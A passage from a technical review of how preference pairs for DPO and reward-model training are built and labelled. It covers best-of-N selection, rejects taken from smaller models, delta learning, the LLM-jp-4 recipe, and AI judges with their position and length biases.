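It is less clear why the extreme tail does harm. Xiao and colleagues argue that the expected margin between best and worst grows with the number of draws, until the sigmoid in the DPO loss flattens out and the model stops learning from the pair. But their argument puts the reward model's scores into the loss, while the actual DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved. Their training curves are better evidence, and they suggest overfitting. Among six datasets with the same chosen responses, the one with the lowest-scoring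 rejected responses reached the lowest training loss but did not produce the best model. The worst of several hundred responses may often be broken in some obvious way, so the model can learn to tell it from the chosen response without learning much about quality.

Xiao and colleagues propose a shortcut for developers who can't generate 200 responses. They choose the response with the highest reward among all $n$ and reject the one with the lowest reward among five random responses, which they describe as an effective proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$. This is inaccurate for normally distributed rewards. The lowest of five draws averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu - 2\sigma$ just 11% of the time. It would take about 27 draws for the lowest to average two standard deviations below the mean.

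The shortcut still works, since performance rose for all four models as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last step. The table above suggests that this is because the lowest of five scores falls between $\mu$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ 86% of the time, and responses from anywhere in that range work about equally well.

The gains are modest for the amount of sampling required. With 400 draws per prompt and a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 49.1%. Other researchers had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five draws, and 53.7% with five draws and a different loss called SimPO. Without the length correction, the model trained with 400 draws had the highest win rate, at 50.2%, and the two earlier models each had 47.5%.

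### Mixed margins and shared openings

Reward model scores are a noisy measure of the contrast between two responses. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating 48,000 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of parentheses or a one-sentence summary at the end. Each prompt combines four to six requirements, and a response's score is the share it meets. The researchers could therefore set the scores of the chosen and rejected responses exactly.

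Pairs with a large difference in score generally trained better models than pairs with a small one, but a mixture of the two often did best. The difference between the responses also mattered more than how many requirements the chosen response met. Models trained on moderately difficult prompts generalised best, even to harder tasks. Very hard prompts produced few usable pairs, because the model rarely wrote a response good enough to be chosen. Models also learned less from these prompts when the number of pairs was the same.

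Kim and colleagues also tested pairs whose two responses begin with the same text. They built these with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial responses. At each step the model writes several continuations and completes each one a few times, and each continuation gets the average score of its completed versions. Two continuations of the same text with clearly different scores then form a pair.

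In the DPO loss, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token of the shared opening adds the same amount to $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, the two log-ratios in the loss. These amounts cancel, and only the text after the split affects training. With two independent responses, the model has to learn which of many differences made one of them better. Shared openings gave a small but consistent improvement, and results varied less between training configurations. However, tree search takes more computation than independent sampling.

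### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Some developers use their pairs to train a reward model instead of a policy. Pace and colleagues (2024) found in *West-of-N* that pairing the best and worst responses from a pool of $N$ can improve a reward model. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what the reward model learns from such pairs and how this depends on $N$.

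They begin with a simplified case, in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ draws and the rejected response is a separate draw from the base distribution. Let $P_N$ be the best-of-N distribution and $P$ the base distribution. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the data include $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected in proportion to $P_N(y)P(y')$, and the reverse in proportion to $P_N(y')P(y)$. When the two appear together, $y$ is therefore the chosen one with probability

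$$\frac{P_N(y)P(y')}{P_N(y)P(y') + P_N(y')P(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{P_N(y)}{P(y)} - \log\frac{P_N(y')}{P(y')}\right).$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with $\log(P_N/P)$ as the reward. For a response at quantile $u$ of the base distribution, when each single response is very unlikely, the ratio $P_N/P$ is the best-of-N density $Nu^{N-1}$. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns

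$$r_N(u) = (N-1)\log u + \text{constant}.$$

The learned reward always rises with $u$, so it ranks every pair of responses correctly even though the training data contain no scores. Raising $N$ spreads the rewards further apart without changing their order. This helps when data are limited, because the reward model can make larger errors before it misorders two responses.

The drawback is that a large $N$ makes pairs with a below-median chosen response very rare. They occur only when all $N$ draws fall below the median, which happens with probability $0.5^N$.

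| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned margin between the 90th percentile and the median | 0.59 | 1.76 | 8.8 |
| Chosen response is outside the top 10% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| Chosen response is below the median | 25% | 6% | 0.002% |

At $N = 16$, the data have almost no comparisons between two below-average responses and few between two middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a loss of connectivity. As $N$ grows, pairing best against random compares one top response with everything else, and pairing best against worst repeatedly compares the same two extremes. The reward model then has little data for ranking the responses in the middle.

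In practice, developers take the rejected response from the same $N$ draws as the chosen one, so the formula no longer holds exactly. The better response wins every time, and the reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the margins without limit. If the rewards are bounded, the result still approaches the simplified case, where the rejected response is drawn independently, as $N$ grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ when the best response is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst.

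Pukdee and colleagues advise developers to use a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and a small $N$ with more pairs when labels are cheap. They tested this with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating an existing reward model's preferences as the true ones. A new reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at $N = 16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$. The first set needed a quarter of the pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384).

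On synthetic data, small $N$ eventually became more accurate than large $N$, and with 131,072 pairs $N = 2$ was about 10% more accurate than $N = 8$. On the real data, small $N$ eventually matched the accuracy of large $N$ but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that middling comparisons may have mattered less in the real-data test.

The advice for scarce labels depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. Pukdee and colleagues write that an annotator needs only about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which would be four for $N = 16$, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs at $N = 16$ would therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$. A large $N$ saves labels only if the annotator can pick the best of 16 at a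 glance, as might be possible with images, or if the developer also trains on the tournament's comparisons.

A developer can also widen particular margins by changing which responses the model samples. The margin between two responses is $(N-1)\log(u/v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are their quantiles, so it is close to zero if few samples fall between them. To teach a reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, the developer needs plenty of mediocre answers in between. Pukdee and colleagues tested this at $N = 4$ by changing how common different score ranges were. On a harmlessness dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy on school math problems, where the difficult comparisons are between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones. All these experiments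 measured reward model accuracy, and it is unclear how much of the effect would carry over to a policy.

### Pairs from the model's own responses

So far, both responses in each pair have come from the model being trained. This on-policy data is useful because it targets mistakes the model actually makes. Making a response less likely has little direct effect if the model would almost never have written it.

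Some evidence supports this view. In the earlier comparison of RSO with DPO, most of RSO's lead on the assistant task came from using the model's own responses. Khaki and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward model trained only on WebGPT's human comparisons. DPO on those comparisons gave Llama-2-7B a win rate of 65.6%, while DPO on the best and worst of Llama's own responses, as scored by the reward model, gave 69.2%. Both datasets relied on the same human judgments, so the source of the responses probably explains the gain, although the gain is no larger than the statistical error.

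The best source of response pairs may depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025) found in *SimpleMix* that on-policy pairs worked better for math and code, while pairs from other models worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Mixing the two worked better than using either alone.

### Rejects from smaller models

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by fine-tuning them on GPT-4o solutions that had passed their tests, then by running DPO on 24,248 other prompts. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected response had failed at least one test. For each model being trained (the student), only the source of the rejected responses varied. The table shows what percentage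 of the students' solutions to 5,000 new problems passed.

| Student | Before DPO | More fine-tuning on chosen responses | DPO, student's own rejects | DPO, rejects from the original model of the same size | DPO, rejects from smaller Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4 to 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 to 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7 to 65.5 |
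| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 to 67.5 |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller source, rejected responses from the smaller source worked better than both kinds of same-size rejects. DPO with the student's own mistakes made the 7B and 14B students worse.

The smaller sources also needed less computation, an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of what the original model of the student's size would need. The smallest did not always need the least, however. The 0.5B model wrote much longer responses than the others and took 1.22 GPU-hours to produce a set of candidates that took the 3B model 0.64 GPU-hours.

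The results for math are weaker. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 72B student scored 91.8% with its own rejects and between 91.5% and 91.7% with rejects from the 0.5B, 7B and 14B models. Among the smaller Qwen models, only the 32B model's rejects led to a higher score, 92.7%, though rejects from two small Llama models led to 92.0%.

Cai and colleagues then tested what makes a reject useful. They gave the 14B student rejects from other prompts, so it couldn't learn from them which mistakes were specific to a problem. It scored 62.0%, compared with 62.6% for matched rejects and 60.9% for gibberish of the same length. More than half of the gain over gibberish therefore came from general features of the weaker models' code. When the words in the mismatched code were shuffled so that it no longer made sense, the student scored 61.7%.

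They also tested whether it mattered how likely the student was to write each reject. From eight candidates per prompt, they selected rejects that were either likely or unlikely under the student's reference policy. They kept only prompts on which the selected rejects passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With the 1.5B model as the source, unlikely rejects gave a score of 63.1% and likely ones gave 61.9%.

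Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a student's own mistakes are often near misses, which share most of their code with the right answer. If a task calls for the largest number in a list, a near miss might work for most lists but return zero if every number is negative. Lowering the probability of that response also lowers the probability of the correct code in it. A response that returns the smallest number gives a cleaner contrast with the right answer.

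This seems to conflict with the *Index SLM Technical Report*, in which responses from outside the model caused excessive refusals. But those were chosen responses, and Cai and colleagues varied only the rejected ones. Their student models had also already trained on GPT-4o's solutions, so the chosen responses were probably closer to what those models would write. The two results are consistent if only the chosen response needs to be something the model could plausibly write.

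### A stronger model paired with a weaker one

In some datasets, neither response comes from the model in training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what it could write. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. On average across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with much stronger supervision from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on the weak responses alone can make a model worse because it teaches the model to imitate them. Preference training instead moves the model in the direction from the worse response to the better one, and can lead it to write responses better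 than both.

This approach needs no judge because the label depends only on which model wrote each response. Some labels will be wrong because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, but such errors are rare when the gap between the two models is large enough.

The Allen Institute for AI used the idea in 2025 for Olmo 3, its family of fully open models. For the version that reasons before answering, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses alone did not help, but DPO on the pairs did. Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their 72B student. More fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions barely changed its score, but adding rejected solutions from a 7B model raised it by more than two points.

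However, if one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise which model wrote each response. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in safety training, pairs drawn from several models improved scores on general benchmarks but left the trained models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The worst results came from pairing chosen responses from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, with rejected responses from the trained model itself. Models trained only on their own responses resisted jailbreaks much better.

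Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how easily a linear classifier can separate chosen from rejected responses in multi-model data. This lets the policy learn surface features, such as tone or format, instead of the reason for refusing. A jailbreak prompt can then get a harmful answer that has the surface features of a chosen response.

Delta learning pairs have the same weakness in principle, since the label depends entirely on which model wrote the response. Using two models from one family, as Olmo 3 does, probably reduces the differences in style but doesn't remove them. Cai and colleagues measured only code and math, where tests can detect that a model has learned style but not substance. Refusals have no comparable test, so on current evidence it is safer to have the model write both responses.

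### A complete recipe: LLM-jp-4

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) gives a full set of pairing rules. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models, with versions of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The developers built a separate dataset for each version from its own responses, so the data were on-policy for both.

The developers took most of the prompts at random from the SFT data and added a set of safety prompts. The SFT model wrote four responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0. An AI judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored every response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The developers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Ties are common because the scores are whole numbers. The developers picked at random among responses tied for first and kept up to two of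 those tied for last, so some prompts had two pairs.

Each pair then had to pass two score filters. For helpfulness, the best response had to score above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. For safety, it had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point. The table applies the helpfulness filters to four examples.

| Scores of the four responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 5 | One pair: 9 over 5 |
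| 9, 8, 5, 5 | Two pairs: 9 over each 5 |
| 8, 8, 7, 7 | No pair, because the margin is too small |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | No pair, because the best response is too weak |

Pairing the best response with the worst produces a pair even when every response is bad. The minimum score for the best response guards against this. The developers also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, since AI judges tend to favor longer answers. They told the judge to ignore the length of the reasoning before the answer, because the prompts called for low, medium or high reasoning effort.

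After filtering, 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Some sources lost far more than others. For the smaller model, math prompts from one dataset yielded 5,000 pairs at low effort, 5,000 at medium effort, and only 874 at high effort, perhaps because the four answers more often deserved the same score.

The recipe is consistent with much of the evidence on pairing. If scores are roughly normal, the lowest of four responses lies about one standard deviation below the mean, well inside the range that worked for Xiao and colleagues. The filters also remove pairs with narrow margins, which did badly. The developers set $\beta$ to 0.5 in the DPO loss, five times the value in the Index SLM report, so training should move the policy less far from the SFT model.

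The choice of judge is open to question. gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the answers in the SFT data, so it was often scoring responses from a model trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues evaluated only the finished models, which outscored the similarly sized gpt-oss-20b on Japanese conversation. Without scores from before DPO, we can't tell how much the preference pairs contributed.

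## How an AI model labels a pair

An AI model can judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. The simplest method is to ask the model a multiple-choice question and read the probability it assigns to each answer. Anthropic labelled its harmlessness data this way for Constitutional AI in 2022, and most later methods change one part of that procedure.

### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the other 140,335 by following examples. The researchers sampled both responses to each prompt from the model they had just fine-tuned on rewritten answers. According to the original paper, these responses were new, although Lambert describes them as coming from an earlier RLHF dataset. Reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model, so the pairs were on-policy at first.

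A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no further training, then labelled each pair. Its prompt contained the conversation, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers drew the principle at random from a list of 16. One principle calls for the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The prompt began with a few worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle.

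The researchers took the probabilities the feedback model gave to (A) and (B) and rescaled them to sum to one, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. If the model gives 0.30 to (A), 0.10 to (B) and the rest to other text, the label is 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B). This is a soft label, whereas a hard label records only that (A) won. Soft labels gave much better results. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning answers with a probability of 75% were right about 75% of the time.

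The AI model labels each pair using one of sixteen principles, so a badly worded principle affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. A reward model trained on all these labels together gave more robust scores than one trained on labels that all used the same principle. People still wrote the principles and worked examples and supplied all the helpfulness labels.

Bai and colleagues also had a feedback model reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually made clear which response the model would choose, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. The narrower limit discards most of the information about confidence, since 61% and 99% both become 60%.

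### From two tokens to a reward model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had the company's PaLM 2 Large model relabel pairs that people had already labelled, so they could check each AI label against a human one. The pairs came from three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

The prompt for comparing two summaries has up to four parts. A preamble describes the task, either in a sentence or two or in more detail, with definitions of qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Optional worked examples come next, followed by the text and its two candidate summaries. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the model's next token is likely to be "1" or "2".

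Labelling with written reasoning takes two calls. In the first, the researchers replace the ending with a request to explain which summary is better, and the labeller writes a rationale. In the second, they add the rationale and the usual ending to the original prompt, then read the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2". A softmax turns these into the probability that the first response is better:

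$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}.$$

Bai and colleagues used the same rescaling. For harmlessness, the developer prompts the model to pick the more harmful response, and so has to reverse the result before training on it.

The reward model then learns from the soft label through the loss

$$-p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its scores for the two responses. With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary reward model loss. In general, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = p$, which means a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.6 therefore calls for a margin of 0.41 and a label of 0.9 for a margin of 2.2, while a hard label always rewards a wider margin. Under the 40% to 60% limit in Constitutional AI, no label calls for a margin above 0.41.

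The standard DPO loss does not take $p$ as an input, so a developer who uses it has to round each label to a win or a loss. A pair labelled 0.51 then counts as much as one labelled 0.99, unless the developer drops pairs labelled close to 0.5.

### What changes agreement with human labels

Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human choice on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. The table shows the percentages for six of their prompts.

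| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short preamble, reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning, two examples | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Reasoning added 1.2 to 1.4 points with the short preamble but at most 0.6 with the detailed one. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and only without reasoning. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, the researchers tested ten random ones, one at a time. The best of these reached 76.1%, the same as using no example.

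The size of the labeller mattered much more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. Random guessing would give 50%.

Lee and colleagues consider 78% good because an earlier study estimated that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of this dataset. But they tested the labeller only on summary pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. Those pairs are probably easier than average, so the comparison makes the AI labeller look better than it is.

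Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 rationales per pair and averaging the resulting probabilities. A single rationale at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, had given 78.0% agreement on summaries. Averaging 16 rationales lowered this to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at a temperature of 1. Four rationales gave nearly the same results as 16, so the cause was probably the temperature and not the number of rationales. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling produces worse rationales. One rationale sampled at a temperature of 1 praised a summary for mentioning a diagnosis that appeared only in the other summary.

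By contrast, Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging over five rationales on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two tests used different models and tasks. Averaging is also more likely to improve on a single randomly sampled rationale than on the most probable one.

Small gains in agreement may improve the trained policy. In a single comparison of two policies, one trained with a prompt that reached 78.0% agreement and the other with a prompt that reached 76.1%, human raters preferred the first policy's summaries 59% of the time.

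### Position bias and order swapping

A labeler may favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues had each model label the same summary pairs twice, swapping the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, Small for 21% and Extra-Small for 56%. A labeler that picked positions at random would do so 50% of the time. When Large chose the same position both times, it was the first in 94% of cases, while Small and Extra-Small nearly always chose the second.

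The usual remedy is to average the two results. Suppose the labeller gives response A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The final label for A is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.40}{2} = 0.55.$$

With only one call, the label would have been either 0.70 or 0.40, depending on which response happened to come first.

Averaging the two probabilities still loses information when the bias is strong. Suppose the labeller's real preference for A is 1 in log-odds, which alone would give a label of 0.73. Suppose also that appearing first adds 3 and appearing second subtracts 3. The labeller then gives A probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55. The label still favors A, but the reward model learns that the two responses are almost equal. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the preference of 1, provided that position adds and subtracts the same amount. *DIAL*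 (2026), a method for combining several AI judges with a few human comparisons, builds on a similar idea by estimating the effect of order separately from how well the judges match human preferences.

Averaging also can't correct an error that occurs in both orders. If a labeller gives the worse response a probability of 0.80 in both positions, perhaps because that response is longer or resembles the labeller's own writing, the average is still 0.80.

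Newer models' verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The verdict failed to reverse with the order in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, and swapping the order produced errors in 31.4% of cases on average and 24.4% for the best judge. The advertising test also counts changes to or from a tie as errors, so its rates are not directly comparable with those for PaLM 2.

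The size of the bias can differ greatly between current models. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 142 inconsistent verdicts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908 cases, Claude picked the summary shown second both times, and in one it picked the summary shown first both times.

The layout of the prompt can reverse a judge's position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian at about the same length, then had four judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and the layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the second position 3.6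 times as often as the first when the article came after the summaries, but stuck to the first position 52 times as often as the second when the article came before them. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured with one prompt will be the same with another.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which response is better. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality. This is a particular concern for on-policy pairs, because two responses from one model are often similar.

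Zarei and colleagues let the judge declare a tie and had it assess each criterion before giving its verdict. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. They tested only consistency, so the result doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Each tie also removes a pair from the preference data.

### Scoring responses instead of comparing them

LLM-jp-4's developers scored each response separately and built pairs from the scores. When there are many responses, this takes far fewer model calls than comparing them two at a time. For 16 responses, scoring takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

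Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known dataset of this kind, *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the four responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written description of what each score meant for each aspect and had it explain its ratings. It rated all four responses to a prompt together so that it would hold them to the same standard.

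One prompt asked for the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 rated a short answer from Falcon-40B a 3, its own answer a 4, and longer answers from two other models a 5 each. Those ratings alone would produce five pairs and one tie, but the researchers averaged each response's ratings on four aspects, including instruction-following, before comparing responses. The whole dataset has 340,025 of about 383,802 possible pairs, presumably because the rest were tied.

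GPT-4 also critiqued each response separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Cui and colleagues tested both kinds of score by training reward models on them, along with other data. The model trained on the four aspect scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the one trained on the overall scores. The gap was wider on WebGPT's comparisons, which neither model had trained on, at 65.2% against 62.0%. The difference could come from splitting quality into aspects or from rating the responses together, since the two kinds of score differ in both ways.

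According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), UltraFeedback-Binarized, a widely used version of the dataset, nevertheless uses the overall score to pair the best response with another chosen at random.

GPT-4's judgments often differ from human ones. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 comparisons, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6%. The students agreed with one another only 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because ties were allowed. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independently trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings.

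Later developers adapted the UltraFeedback prompt. In the *Tulu 3* (2024) version, the judge rates each response before giving its reason. A language model generates text in order, so a reason written after the rating can't affect it. With the prompt in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the judge reads one response, writes a brief justification in Japanese, and then gives its rating.

Scoring a response on its own removes the position bias between two candidates, but another kind can appear. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores affects which score the judge picks. When a prompt contains several criteria, their order matters too. The paper proposes repeating the judgment with the options in a balanced set of orders and combining the results, which takes more calls to the model.

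### Using the scores directly in training

With a judge that scores responses, a developer can skip both the pairs and the reward model. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward. To get a finer score than a whole number, they read the probability of every rating and take the weighted average:

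$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the judge gives a 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36. The same calculation would help a developer who does want pairs, because weighted averages rarely tie, while whole-number ratings often do, as happened with LLM-jp-4.

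Reward models usually learn from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, its responses look less like that training data, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem because its general-purpose judge does not depend on such data. But the judge has to run on every response throughout training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels each pair once. To reduce the computation, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Raters still preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model whose labels came from a judge of the same size.

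### Judges trained to reason first

Bai and colleagues read their labels from the next token, but Lambert writes that developers now more commonly have the judge explain its reasoning and then choose. Some researchers train a model specifically for this. *RM-R1* (2025) and *Think-RM* (2025) both describe fine-tuning a model on examples of careful reasoning about which response is better, then using reinforcement learning to improve its judgments. The researchers add reinforcement learning partly because models that only imitate such examples tend to overfit to their patterns.

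In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge typically receives a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a reference label and 0 when it doesn't. The reference labels often come from people, so the judge is trained on human judgments even if no person labels the new pairs.

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and this reward can't detect that. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore adds a second reward for giving the same reasons as people do, which is higher when those reasons come early in the judge's list. This reward uses average precision. At each reason that matches one of the person's, it takes the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match, then averages these shares. Suppose a person gave two reasons and the judge lists three, including both of the person's. If the matching reasons come first and second, the reward is 1. If they come second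 and third, it is $(1/2 + 2/3)/2$, or about 0.58.

Training can also target position bias. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes exactly two responses, and its prompt contains an instruction to ignore their order and length. The survey of reward modeling describes a more direct approach, rewarding the judge for reaching the correct verdict in both orders.

Lambert thinks most developers do not need a specially trained judge, because the leading general models already get extensive training in judging. The exception is a task that depends on private information. Several specialised judges are publicly available, but few documented training recipes use them.

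### Rubrics written for each prompt

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" applies to every prompt, so the judge has to work out what it means in each case. A rubric instead lists what a good response to one particular prompt should contain, so the judge answers several narrow questions rather than one broad one. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric contains hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as avoiding irrelevant details.

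An AI model usually writes the rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong model writes one for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide to what an expert would want. A judge scores responses against the rubric, and the researchers use the scores as rewards in GRPO. One prompt for writing science rubrics, which Lambert reproduces, calls for 7 to 20 items. Essential, important and optional items have weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2.

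Suppose a short rubric has an essential item worth 5, an important one worth 3, an optional one worth 1, and a mistake worth −2. A response that meets only the first two items and avoids the mistake scores 8. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7. A developer building a preference pair can label the first response as chosen and the second as rejected, and can see which items decided the label. But the weights are also a judgment, and the label would reverse if the mistake carried no penalty.

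Developers mostly use rubrics for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can't check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics also help when a program can check the answer. A rubric can penalise false steps that a check of the final answer misses. Writing a rubric for every prompt adds to the cost, so developers often start from a general one for each subject.

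### Combining a judge with a simple rule

A judge adds little for some pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues labelled pairs by always choosing the larger model's response, then had GPT-4o label the same pairs. Training on either set of labels gave similar results on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2.

The Allen Institute for AI uses both kinds of label for Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs, another 125,000 follow the rule based on model size, and 10,000 more come from longer conversations. The developers had first tried to improve an older set of judged pairs by having newer models write the responses, but *Olmo 3* (2025) reports no gain from this. The judged pairs became much more useful once the developers used a pool of 23 models of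 varying ability to make sure that the responses differed clearly in quality. The two kinds of pair improved different skills, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

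## Systematic biases in AI labels

An AI labeller's consistent errors do more harm than its random ones. Random errors mostly average out over many pairs, whereas the policy learns a consistent error as part of its goal.

### Random and consistent errors

The table compares how often the longer response is chosen under two hypothetical kinds of labelling error, using pairs that differ in length. In the first, 10% of labels flip at random. In the second, the labeller ignores quality in 10% of pairs and picks the longer response.

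| How often people would choose it | After random flips | When length decides 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 47% | 47.6% | 52.3% |
| 20% | 26% | 28% |

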